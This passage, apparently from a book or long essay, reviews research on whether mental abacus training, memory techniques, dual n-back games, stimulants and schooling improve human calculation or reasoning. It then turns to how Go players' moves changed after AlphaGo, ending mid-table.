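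Being good with numbers may still help someone check a machine's work. Thomas Fuller, an African enslaved in Virginia in the 18th century, never learned to read or write. When he was about 70, two visitors asked him how many seconds a man has lived who is 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours old. After a minute and a half he answered 2,210,500,800. One visitor, who had worked it out on paper, said this was too high. Fuller correctly replied that the visitor had forgotten the leap years. He found the mistake because he knew the calculation had to account for them. The visitor's arithmetic was otherwise correct, so repeating it faster would not have exposed the mistake.

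## The mental abacus

Mental abacus is a technique for doing arithmetic by imagining an abacus, moving its beads as on a real one, and reading off the answer. This comes closer than any other method to installing a calculating device in the mind through training. Children in Japan, China, India and Singapore learn it at school or in after-school courses. Researchers have taught it to schoolchildren who did not choose it, which makes its effects easier to separate from talent.

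### How a soroban works

Most courses use the soroban, the Japanese form of the abacus. Each column stands for one digit, with the ones on the right, then the tens, then the hundreds. A horizontal beam crosses the columns. Each column has four beads worth 1 each below the beam and one bead worth 5 above it. A bead counts only when the user has pushed it against the beam. Pushing the upper bead and two lower beads to the beam makes 7, and a column can show any digit from 0 to 9.

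Suppose a child wants to add 38 to 27. The tens column shows 2 and has to go up by 3, but only two of its lower beads are still free. Since 3 = 5 − 2, the child brings the upper bead down to the beam and moves the two lower beads away from it. The ones column shows 7 and has to go up by 8, but a column can show at most 9. Since 8 = 10 − 2, the child takes 2 away from the ones and adds 1 to the tens.

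| Move | Beads in the tens column | Beads in the ones column | Number shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 27 | two lower | upper and two lower | 27 |
| Add 30 (as 50 − 20) | upper | upper and two lower | 57 |
| Take 2 from the ones | upper | upper | 55 |
| Add 1 to the tens | upper and one lower | upper | 65 |

The child only needs to know which pairs of numbers add up to 5 and which add up to 10, not sums like 7 + 8 = 15. Some sums use both kinds of pair. To add 7 to 6, the child adds 1 to the tens and takes 3 from the ones. Only one lower bead is in play in the ones column, so the child takes away 3 by removing the 5 and adding 2. This leaves 3 in the ones column and 13 on the abacus.

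Someone who works this way is a human computer. In Turing's terms, the beads are the store, and the child's drilled movements serve as the executive unit and the control. Unlike de Prony's clerks, who left a written record of every step, a soroban user erases the previous number with each move. Once the beads show 65, no one can tell from the abacus which numbers were added, and anyone who doubts the answer has to calculate again.

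### From real beads to imagined ones

The psychologists David Barner and Michael Frank, who studied the technique in India and the United States, write on Frank's blog that children start to use an imagined abacus after some months of practice on a real one. At first many of them move their fingers in the air as if the beads were there. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2016), a review of the research, reports that experts eventually calculate without moving their fingers. The best users can add two-digit numbers as fast as somebody calls them out, and hold a conversation while they calculate.

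Mental abacus users can talk while they calculate, which is a clue to how the technique works. Most people do mental arithmetic partly by saying the numbers to themselves, and untrained college students calculate much worse if they have to speak at the same time. Speech disrupts abacus users less, but they have far more trouble if they have to do something else with their hands. Wearing a blindfold or keeping their hands still makes no difference, so the technique seems to depend on planning the hand movements rather than seeing or feeling them.

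Li and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment in which Hatano and colleagues questioned abacus experts while the experts added ten numbers of three to five digits. Simple non-mathematical questions did not slow the experts down or cause more mistakes, but mathematical questions were very hard for them. Hatano's group later tested the memory of three national champions. The champions could repeat much longer strings of digits than other people, but they were no better at remembering letters or the names of fruit. A task using images and positions interfered more with their memory for digits, while a task using listening and speaking interfered more with their memory for letters.

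Brain scans are consistent with these experiments. During calculation, abacus experts rely more on areas that process images and positions, while untrained people rely more on areas that process language. Li and colleagues also describe a 57-year-old woman who had used mental abacus since childhood and then had a stroke on the right side of her brain. Two months later, her image of the abacus was so fragile that she could not use it to remember digits, and after six months she still found it difficult to form the image.

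The imagined abacus is much smaller than a real one. In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Frank and Barner tested children in India and concluded that the children store each column as a separate object in visual working memory. Users can hold only three or four columns at once, which is about as many objects as people in general can hold in visual memory. Four columns contain 20 beads, far too many to remember one by one, but they can't show a number above 9,999. Li and colleagues write that experts can usually calculate with numbers of ten digits or more. If the limit applies to experts too, they must work on a few columns at a time or remember part of the number in some other way. The technique makes good use of a small working memory, but there is no sign in these experiments that it enlarges it.

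### Three years in an Indian school

The experts in those experiments had chosen to learn the abacus and may have had unusually good visual memories before they started. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of the technique's effects on ordinary children at a charitable school in Vadodara, India. More than 80% of the pupils came from families that earned less than $2,000 a year.

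The researchers randomly assigned 204 children, aged five to seven, to an abacus group of 100 and a control group of 104. For three years, both groups had three hours of mathematics a week on top of their normal lessons. The abacus group spent the extra time on the soroban, mainly with real beads in the first year and increasingly with imagined ones after that. The control group used ordinary textbooks, which included exercises in fast mental calculation. This was a demanding comparison because both groups received the same amount of extra teaching. Data were collected every year from 88 of the abacus children and 99 of the control children.

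The results below are effect sizes (*d*), the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive number means the abacus group did better. The last column gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Test after three years | Effect size (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (the researchers' own test) | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
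| Understanding of place value | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.57 |
| Woodcock–Johnson calculation test | 0.24 | −0.05 to 0.52 |
| Wechsler test of mathematical fluency | 0.13 | −0.15 to 0.42 |
| Verbal working memory | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| Rotating shapes in the mind | −0.06 | −0.34 to 0.23 |
| Raven's test of reasoning | −0.14 | −0.43 to 0.15 |

An effect size of 0.60 means that the average abacus child did better than about 73% of the control group on the researchers' own arithmetic test, which they had designed around what children learn at this age. The difference was much smaller on the two standard tests, Woodcock–Johnson and Wechsler, which contain fewer such problems. On Raven's test, where children choose the piece that completes a pattern, the abacus group did slightly worse, but that could easily be due to chance. Three years of moving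 imaginary beads also had almost no effect on spatial working memory, the ability to remember where things are for a few seconds, although the technique depends on it.

Verbal working memory is a possible exception, but most of the abacus group's advantage appeared in the first year, when the children were still learning to use the real abacus. Barner and colleagues therefore doubted that it was related to the later gains in arithmetic. The two groups were equally anxious about mathematics at the end of the trial, so greater confidence probably does not explain the gains either.

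### A head start for the abacus group

By chance, the random assignment produced unequal groups, and the abacus children did better on the arithmetic and Wechsler tests before training. Judging from the reported statistics, they were ahead by about 0.4 in arithmetic, so much of the final difference of 0.60 may have been there from the start. On the Wechsler test, they began about 0.3 ahead and finished 0.13 ahead.

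The researchers dealt with this by comparing how quickly the children's scores grew. The abacus group improved faster than the control group on the arithmetic test and on Woodcock–Johnson, by a margin that chance would not easily explain, but not on the Wechsler test or on place value. Growth is better evidence than the final scores, but it does not fully solve the problem. If the abacus children were ahead at the first test only by luck, their lead would have shrunk without training, and the true effect of the abacus is larger than it looks. If they really were better at arithmetic, they might have pulled further ahead anyway. Barner and colleagues advised caution about the size of the gains until somebody repeated the trial.

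The researchers also compared children by how good their spatial memory was at the start. The weaker half could remember an average of 1.9 positions in a grid and the stronger half 3.7, while an adult can remember about 6.4. Abacus children in the stronger half improved much more at arithmetic than control children did. Those in the weaker half did no better than if they had spent the time on ordinary mathematics. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing that the training worked, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak, but the result makes sense because the technique requires the user to keep an image in mind.

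A later brain-imaging study, *Long-term abacus training gains in children are predicted by medial temporal lobe*, followed children from second to fifth grade and also found that some were more likely to benefit than others. These children differed in the anatomy and connections of the medial temporal lobe, which helps form long-term memories. Gamm, the German calculator who recites large powers, used part of the same region when he calculated.

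These results partly answer the question of talent or practice that the mental calculators left open. Ordinary children can learn the technique in a crowded classroom, and it seems to make them better at arithmetic. How much they gain appears to depend on abilities they already had, which the training did not improve.

### One year in an American school

Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues (2017), in *A One-Year Classroom-Randomized Trial of Mental Abacus Instruction*, tried a shorter course at a public school in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned whole classes of first- and second-graders, most of them six or seven years old, and analysed the results of 164 children. The control classes had five 40-minute periods of ordinary mathematics a week. The abacus classes spent three of those five periods on the soroban.

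After a year, the abacus classes had no advantage in arithmetic. Their scores rose by about one percentage point less than the control group's, a difference well within the range of chance. They gained about seven points more on place value, a result of borderline statistical significance. Reasoning and spatial working memory improved by about the same amount in both groups.

The abacus children made slightly more mistakes on a test where they had to press a key for some pictures but not others. They also responded faster, which probably explains the mistakes. Abacus courses encourage speed, sometimes over accuracy, because children have to finish the calculation before their mental image of the abacus fades. Shukla lost points at the World Cup because of the same trade-off.

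The American trial provides little evidence about the imagined abacus, because most of the children never learned to use one. At the end of the year, only 21% of the first-graders could read a multi-digit number from a picture of an abacus. The second-graders did better, but only some of them could do simple sums in their heads with the technique. The teachers were also learning the technique, from a company that had to make extra visits during the year. In India, by contrast, an experienced instructor taught all the abacus children. A school that bought a one-year course would probably get much the same result as the American trial, but the trial can't rule out larger gains from a longer course.

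The trial tested the claim, common among companies that sell abacus courses, that the training improves memory and attention in general. Barner and colleagues concluded that mental abacus "is not a tool for making children 'smarter'". Before the final tests, they had also predicted that children with good spatial memory would gain most. The second-graders' place-value scores suggested this, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

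### Five years in China

Chinese researchers have reported wider benefits. In *Dedifferentiation and Transfer in Executive Function and Math Ability*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 72 children who had practised mental abacus for two hours a week from first grade until the start of sixth grade. The 70 children in the control group instead had extra lessons in ordinary subjects, including mathematics and reading. The trained children did better at mathematics and at *executive function*, a group of abilities that includes working memory, holding back a wrong response and switching between rules.

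Executive function and mathematical ability were also more closely related in the trained group. The correlation between them was 0.86 among the abacus children and 0.48 in the control group, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Xu and colleagues think this is because abacus users solve arithmetic problems by controlling a mental image, which requires more executive function than reciting sums does. They also scanned the brains of 59 of the children at rest, and found that the brain connections related to mathematics overlapped more with those related to executive function in the abacus group than in the control group.

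The study's weakness is that the researchers had no mathematics scores from before the training. The differences they report come from tests at the end of the five years. They describe the two groups as matched for age, sex and IQ, but not as randomly assigned. Children with the same IQ can still differ in how good they are at arithmetic, how well they concentrate or how much help they get at home. Any of these could make one group better at both mathematics and executive function five years later.

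Zhejiang University's *Arithmetic skills may “remold” the brain, ZJU scientists find* (2025) nevertheless said that the training "can fundamentally reshape the way children's brains work". The study found that the trained children's brains were different, but it did not show that the training had caused the difference.

An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Abacus Training Affects Math and Task Switching Abilities* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2015), did assign children at random. The researchers recruited 82 children as they started school and gave one group two hours of abacus training a week. The groups had similar IQs at the start and were equally good at holding back a wrong response, but the researchers did not test their mathematics until nine months into the training.

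By then the abacus children were seven points ahead in arithmetic, on a scale where most children score between 40 and 60. By fourth grade they were 16 points ahead, an effect size of about 1.9, more than three times the Indian figure. Since the gap grew so much between the two tests, the training probably caused a good part of it. But ten abacus children had dropped out or missed tests, compared with two in the control group. If those ten had found the abacus hardest, their absence would make the training look better than it was.

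The evidence on executive function was weaker. The children had to press a key on the same side as a dot or on the opposite side, depending on its pattern. The abacus group responded faster, by about 50 milliseconds in fourth grade, but they were also faster when there was only one simple rule to follow. Changing from one rule to the other slowed both groups by about the same amount, so the test provides no evidence that the trained children had become better at switching.

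The laboratory's latest study covers 441 children in grades one to five. Petrova (2026) reports in *Abacus training is linked to better math and memory skills* that the abacus classes did better at arithmetic in every grade, but their advantages in short-term memory and attention were clearest in grades four and five. This is consistent with general benefits taking several years to develop. However, the researchers compared existing classes at a single point in time and had not tested the children before they started. The first-graders were already ahead in arithmetic after only three months of training, so either the abacus works very quickly or some of the classes were better to begin with.

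Studies elsewhere have not filled the gap. *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children* (Ansah, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) reports on 190 children in Ghana who were tested twice, four months apart. The trained children's average score for remembering digits rose from 14.4 to 16.2 out of 30, while the average for untrained children from other schools stayed at 14.3. Both groups improved by similar amounts on Raven's test. Better memory for digits is a narrow benefit, because abacus users practise holding digits in mind, and Hatano's champions showed the same pattern. In *The Role of the Abacus and Physical Exercise in the Cognitive Development*, Carcelén-Fraile, Aibar-Almazán and colleagues (2025) combined abacus lessons with exercise, so it is impossible to tell how much the abacus contributed.

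### How much the studies disagree

The long studies all found that several years of abacus training makes children better at arithmetic, but the size of the improvement varied. This may be partly because the control groups did different things. The Indian control children had three extra hours of mathematics a week, whereas Wang and colleagues' control group simply had no abacus lessons.

The main disagreement is about far transfer. The Indian trial is the stronger evidence because it assigned children at random and tested the same abilities before and after training. It found no lasting improvement in reasoning or spatial memory. Li and colleagues cite a study in Sudan in which children improved on Raven's test after 34 weeks of abacus training, but the Indian children did no better on that test than their schoolmates after three years of training.

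But the Indian trial does not refute Xu and colleagues. It lasted three years instead of five, and its pupils began with unusually poor spatial memories, which may have kept many of them from mastering the technique. It also did not report on holding back responses or switching between rules, two of the three abilities that Xu and colleagues counted as executive function. The American trial tested holding back responses and found no benefit, but only after one year. To settle the matter, researchers would have to assign children at random, give them all the same tests of mathematics and executive function at the start, and train them for five years.

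Even if such a trial confirmed the Chinese results, the abacus would do little to help people keep pace with AI. It can't help them match a machine at arithmetic, since a processor isn't limited to four columns. Better executive function might help somewhat with understanding and checking an AI system's work, because a checker has to concentrate and keep several things in mind. But the tests in these studies measure responses to dots, pictures and digits, often within a second or two, and none of them required a child to find the mistake in a long and unfamiliar argument.

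## Memory practice, brain training and drugs

A mental abacus course is meant to teach arithmetic, whereas brain training companies promise to improve general mental ability. Healthy people who take stimulants often hope for the same improvement. Most brain training focuses on working memory, because people who do well on working memory tests also tend to do well on reasoning tests.

### The student who learned to remember 80 digits

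Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. This number is their *digit span*, and psychologists long treated it as a basic limit of human memory. In 1929 two college students raised theirs to 14 with about 50 hours of practice, but the published study didn't explain how. The psychologist Anders Ericsson recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that he and William Chase, at Carnegie Mellon University, decided to repeat the experiment and watch the method develop. They recruited an undergraduate, Steve Faloon, whom the scientific papers call S.F. The three men published a first account in 1980, and *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) gave a longer one.

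S.F. had an average memory and, for a college student, average intelligence. An experimenter read him random digits, one a second, and he tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed. After each list he described what he had been thinking. With more than 250 hours of practice over about two years, his span rose from 7 digits to about 80.

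For the first four days S.F. repeated the digits to himself, as most people do, and on the fourth day he explained at length why he could not improve any further. On the fifth day his span jumped. He was a very good long-distance runner, and he had started to treat groups of digits as running times. Later he added rules for groups that could not be times. With the digits 3 4 9 2 8 9 6 1 9 4 3, his method worked like this:

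1. He divided the digits into groups of three or four, here 3492, 896 and 1943, and remembered the sound of each group until it was complete.
2. He gave each group a meaning while the next digits were already arriving. 3492 was 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. 896 can't be 8 minutes 96 seconds, so it was a very old man, aged 89.6. 1943 was near the end of the Second World War.
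3. He could keep only three or four groups in the right order, so he arranged longer lists in clusters of up to four groups and remembered the order of the clusters. Five clusters of four groups, with four digits in each group, would hold 80 digits.
4. To recall the list, he went through the clusters in order and turned each meaning back into digits. He usually kept the last group in mind by repeating it to himself.

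Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by choosing the digits themselves. Before S.F. had begun to remember digits as ages, they gave him lists that contained no running times, and his average span fell from about 16 to 12.7. It would probably have fallen further if he had not found workarounds, such as remembering 564 as a mile in 6:04 and noting that he had converted it. When every group could be a running time, his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

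They also found that he was storing the groups in long-term memory. In one test he had to recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a list and repeating it, which should wipe out anything he was remembering only by rehearsing it. He forgot little more than the last group. At the start of the study he could recall almost nothing from an hour's session afterward, but after two years he could recall more than 90% of the digits.

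After three months of practice, Chase and Ericsson tested S.F. on consonants instead of digits. His span was about six, which is normal. Coding digits as running times did not help him with letters, and his working memory had not grown. Even at the end of his training, he never used a group of more than five digits, and he could keep no more than six in mind by repetition. He had learned to hold a few meaningful units at a time in working memory and store the rest in long-term memory, much as Pesenti thought Gamm did with intermediate results in his calculations.

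Other people can learn to do this. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people with average spans who learned to reproduce 80 to 90 digits, though some of the digits were presented more slowly than S.F.'s. They trained by turning digits into historical dates or concrete nouns and placing these along an imagined route.

The same principle explains why experts in other fields seem to have extraordinary memories. A chess master who looks at a position for five seconds can put nearly all 32 pieces back in place, while a novice can place three or four. The master remembers more by recognising familiar patterns in what the novice sees as separate pieces. This is a reason for people who check an AI system's work to study the subject of that work rather than practise remembering digits.

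### The dual n-back task

If S.F.'s method could not enlarge working memory, perhaps an exercise that left no time for such tricks could. The best-known candidate is the *dual n-back* task. Every three seconds, a square appears in one of eight positions on a screen and the player hears one of eight letters. The player presses one key if the square is in the same position as *n* steps earlier, another key if the letter is the same as *n* steps earlier, and both keys if both match. When *n* is 2, a game might go like this:

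| Step | Square | Letter | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left | K | none |
| 2 | bottom right | T | none |
| 3 | top left | R | position (matches step 1) |
| 4 | middle left | T | letter (matches step 2) |
| 5 | top left | R | both (match step 3) |

The player has to remember the last two squares and letters and update them at every step. The program raises *n* when the player does well and lowers it when the player does badly, so the task stays hard.

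Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that this exercise improved *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. Four groups of adults practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They improved more than untrained people on Raven's test or a similar one, and those who practised for more days gained more. This would be far transfer, since the tests look nothing like the game. The effect size was 0.68, which would equal about ten points on the usual IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, after less than eight hours of practice.

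The result persuaded many psychologists and several companies, but the experiment was weak. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* that some groups had only seven or eight people. The 8-day group took a different reasoning test from the others, and the 19-day group had 20 minutes for its test, while the 12-day and 17-day groups had only 10. These differences made it hard to say that more training had produced larger gains. Two of the four groups showed no significant benefit when analysed separately.

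The control groups had also been *passive*, meaning that they did nothing between the two tests. People who spend weeks on a demanding program may expect to improve and try harder on the second test, and they may feel more loyal to the researchers. Comparing them with a passive group can't distinguish these effects from a real gain in ability. Researchers can make that distinction by using an *active* control group, whose members spend the same time on another demanding task that should not improve the ability being tested.

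Redick and colleagues gave 24 young adults 20 sessions of dual n-back training. For comparison, 29 others did 20 sessions of a visual search game, in which they looked for a letter F among similar letters, and 20 did no training. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, working memory, multitasking, knowledge and speed before, halfway through and after the training. Both trained groups got better at the tasks they practiced, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of the tests.

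Ten of the 23 n-back players said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of the 49 people in the other two groups. One said it helped with concentration in class, and another said it helped with memorising orders at work. Their test scores showed no such benefit, which is a good reason to distrust testimonials for brain training.

The researchers had shortened three of the reasoning tests to five or six questions each, which made them too easy to show much improvement. Leaving those tests out did not change the result. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size Jaeggi's group had reported, but it could have missed a small one. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* reports a later trial in which young adults kept their improvement at the n-back game for at least six months but did not get better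 at anything else. In another later trial, reported in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016) found no benefit in 57 people aged 30 to 60.

### Hundreds of studies together

To look for small effects, researchers combine many trials in a *meta-analysis*, which averages their results and gives larger trials more weight. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined several meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and nearly 22,000 participants. The table gives the effect sizes for working memory training. *Near transfer* here means improvement on other memory tests, while the tests of *far transfer* covered abilities such as reasoning, language and mental speed.

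| Studies included | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Only those with active control groups | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Only those with active control groups, corrected | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Publication bias arises because journals prefer positive results, so small trials that find nothing often stay unpublished. The main correction is to fit a line to the trials' results, *effect* = *a* + *b* × *standard error*, where the standard error measures how imprecise a trial is. If small, imprecise trials report larger effects than big ones, *b* is positive. The intercept, *a*, estimates the effect a perfectly precise trial would find.

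In IQ points, the far-transfer effect shrinks from 1.8 in the first row to 0.15 in the last. The corrections were partly a matter of judgement, since Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero when there was no clear sign of an effect. But this matters little, because the effect was only 0.03 before any correction once they left out the trials with passive control groups. An earlier meta-analysis that Redick and colleagues cite shows the same pattern for tests of nonverbal ability, with an average effect of 0.38 in comparisons with untreated groups and zero in comparisons with treated ones.

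In Redick's trial, neither the memory-training group nor the active control group did better on reasoning than people who did nothing. This is evidence that the control task was not improving reasoning itself and so hiding a benefit of memory training. There is also little sign that the average hides large gains by some people. The corrected far-transfer effect was close to zero for children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults, and results varied between trials with active control groups no more than chance would explain.

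The near transfer is real but modest. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found that children gained more on a memory test the more it resembled the training. This would be expected if they had learned ways of doing a certain kind of task, as S.F. had, and it gives little reason to think that their working memory had grown. In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019) combined 50 studies of Cogmed, a widely sold commercial program, and found almost no effect on attention or intelligence.

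Sala and colleagues reached the same conclusion about video games, music lessons, chess lessons and games that combine mental and physical exercise. Music is the most disputed of these. *Near and far transfer* reanalyses a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and argues that it excluded near-transfer results from the figures for music but not from those for the active control groups. With that changed, music lessons had a significant effect. This is a reasonable criticism of the music result, but it doesn't affect the figures for working memory.

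Few studies have tested people on anything they do outside a laboratory. Sport is an exception, because clubs buy training devices that are supposed to sharpen players' attention. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (Fransen, 2024) describes a trial in which nine footballers trained with one of these devices while seven teammates did something else. Coaches' ratings of the nine players' passing accuracy improved relative to the other group's, but their ratings of dribbling and shooting did not. With so few players, all from one team, the difference in passing could easily be chance.

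### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Several recent trials do report wider benefits. In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 89 Chinese children, aged about nine, to memory training, sliding-block puzzles or no training. The memory group played games that required remembering sequences and ignoring distractions, for 40 minutes a day on six school days. When a child made a mistake, the program sometimes taught a memory technique, such as grouping digits.

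The trained children's scores on a 38-question arithmetic test rose by about 7.5 points, while the scores of both control groups fell slightly. That is a very large gain for four hours of games, but the children had just learned to group digits, which may have made test questions like 715 + 42 and 30 × 36 easier. The training gave no advantage at estimating which of two quantities was larger. On a test of resisting distraction, the children who did puzzles improved as much as those who trained their memory.

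Motivation may explain part of the result. The puzzles went back to the easiest level every morning, while the memory games continued from where the child had left off, so the puzzle group may have become bored. That group's spatial memory scores fell during the week. The researchers did not test reasoning, and they tested the children within two days of the last session, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted. One researcher listed a company as an affiliation. Tao and colleagues conclude that training carries over only to tasks that use the same mental processes.

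A 2025 trial, *Executive attention training effects in children aged 4 and 6 years*, reports more far transfer in the younger children. The trained four-year-olds raised their average level on an n-back task from 1.27 to 1.57, while the average for those in the active control group did not change. But working memory and attention are closely related, so this improvement is not very far transfer. *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children*, a 2025 pilot study of about 60 children, found no gain in fluid intelligence, either immediately after the training or later. A pilot of this size could have missed a small effect.

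The most useful benefit appeared in older adults. *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* (2026) tested their *prospective memory*, or remembering to do something at the right time, with a game that simulates everyday life. Those who had trained several mental abilities improved more than a control group at remembering both regular tasks, such as taking medicine after breakfast, and one-off errands. Those who had trained only working memory improved more than the control group on the regular tasks alone. If these gains carry over to real life, they could help people live independently for longer, but they provide little evidence about whether a healthy 30-year-old could learn to reason better.

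Older adults also seem to gain more from longer courses. In *Cognitive and Psychological Transfer Effects of Length-Dependent Working Memory Training*, Padulo, Cascone and colleagues (2026) compared three one-hour sessions with eighteen and found that the specific cognitive benefits seemed to grow with the number of sessions. People normally get better at the kinds of task they practise more, so this result is not evidence of a general gain. None of these trials is large enough to outweigh the earlier meta-analyses, and the positive trials mostly found benefits on tasks that had something in common with the training.

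### Stimulants

Drugs work in hours instead of weeks, and they don't depend on a particular exercise. The two most studied in healthy people are methylphenidate (Ritalin), prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, prescribed for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Roberts and colleagues found average effects on healthy adults' mental performance of 0.21 for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil. Methylphenidate helped most with recalling information and staying attentive, with effects of a little over 0.4.

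Most of the trials behind those averages used short, simple tests. Franke and colleagues (2017) used chess, which requires planning several moves ahead. On different days, 39 male players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo, without knowing which. They played 15-minute games against a computer program adjusted to each player's strength. Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved the results. With all three drugs, the players spent longer on their moves and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers excluded those losses, the players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

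The second analysis should be treated with caution, because it ignores a cost that the drugs themselves had caused. But it does suggest that stimulants may help when there is plenty of time. Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of extra effort more directly with the *knapsack problem*. The player sees a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pack the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are:

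- A: 6 kg, worth $30
- B: 5 kg, worth $24
- C: 5 kg, worth $23

A is worth the most, both in total and per kilogram, but packing it leaves no room for anything else. The best choice is B and C, worth $47. Each added item doubles the number of possible selections, so trying them all soon becomes impractical and a good player has to search selectively.

Forty healthy adults attempted knapsack problems after taking methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine (another stimulant) or a placebo. On the drugs, they spent more time and moved more items in and out of the knapsack, but they searched more randomly and the value of what they packed was slightly lower on average. They found the best solution about half the time, with or without a drug. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug, and the other way round. Some of that reversal would happen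 by chance, since people who do unusually well once often do less well the next time, but Bowman and colleagues also attributed it to the more random searching.

A more recent study suggests why people on stimulants work harder without necessarily working better. In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay and colleagues (2025) compared brain scans of children who had taken a prescribed stimulant with scans of children who had not. The scans differed in brain networks linked to wakefulness and reward, not in those that direct attention. Stimulants appeared to reverse the effects of too little sleep on children's brain connections and school grades. The comparison was not a randomised trial, but the researchers also found the changes in brain connections in five healthy adults given methylphenidate.

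A tired person checking a long piece of AI-written software might therefore catch more mistakes with a stimulant, simply by staying awake and continuing to read. Someone who is well rested and already good at the work could get worse at it. The effect wears off within a day, and gains from repeated doses do not accumulate.

### What a year of school is worth

The best evidence that training can raise scores on intelligence tests comes from ordinary education. People with more schooling have higher scores, but that alone proves little, because children who find school easy tend to stay longer. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) therefore combined only studies that had some way of separating the two explanations. These covered more than 600,000 people and used three methods:

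| Method | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had the same score when young but then stayed in education for different lengths of time | 1.2 IQ points |
| Compare people before and after a law that made children stay at school for longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Compare children of almost the same age who fell on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

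The overall average was 3.4 points, an effect size of about 0.23. The highest figure comes from tests of children still at school, and some of that gain may fade. The other two methods mostly used tests taken in middle or old age, so the benefit seems to last for decades. Talent alone cannot easily explain the figure of 2.1 points, because a new law applies to pupils regardless of ability.

A year of school takes roughly 1,000 hours, while a typical n-back course takes about ten. If pupils gained the 3.4 points evenly over the year, ten hours would add 0.03 points, which no trial could detect. The failure of short courses therefore doesn't prove that long and varied training would fail too, but it does make the early claims of large gains in a few weeks very hard to believe. Length alone is not enough, since three years of abacus lessons did not improve Indian children's reasoning any more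 than ordinary mathematics lessons did.

It is also unclear whether school improves general ability or a collection of separate skills that intelligence tests measure. In 2015 Ritchie, Bates and Deary examined the scores of 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. The results best fitted the idea that education had improved particular skills directly, without raising the general factor that makes people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. On that view, school resembles S.F.'s training on a much larger scale, because pupils learn so many methods and facts that some help with almost any test.

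The distinction hardly matters for most purposes, because someone who has learned to read closely, reason with numbers and test an argument can use those skills in many jobs. But it limits how far extra education could help people keep pace with AI. Nobody has shown that the gains continue at the same rate for adults who have already studied for 16 or 20 years. Even if they did, a person would need more than four extra years to gain 15 points, over twice as long as AI took to make its leap on Humanity's Last Exam. Education can't match that rate, but it is more promising as a way for people to keep understanding and checking AI's work, provided they study the subjects they will have to check.

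## Go, chess and mathematics after machines became stronger

The third meaning of thinking like a computer is studying the machines' own methods. Board games provide the best evidence on how well this works. Programs have been far stronger than people at Go and chess for years, and players record every move, so researchers can measure whether the players have improved.

### Go players after AlphaGo

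In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. For decades the best programs were much weaker than professionals. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. Within about two years, anyone could download a superhuman Go program.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for the effect on more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because players seem to learn from AI mainly about the early part. Their judge was KataGo, a program stronger than any person. In every position, KataGo picked its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after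 the one actually played. The score for the player's move was

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gave 47%, the player scored 95.

Average quality had hardly changed in 66 years, but after 2016 it rose steeply. Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that departed from all earlier games in their database. That move naturally came later as the database grew, but after AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier again. The table compares the quality of these new moves with that of all other moves, in percentage points of win rate. The zero baseline is the quality of other moves before AlphaGo, and the figures are adjusted for differences between players and between stages of the game.

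| | Before strong AI | After strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

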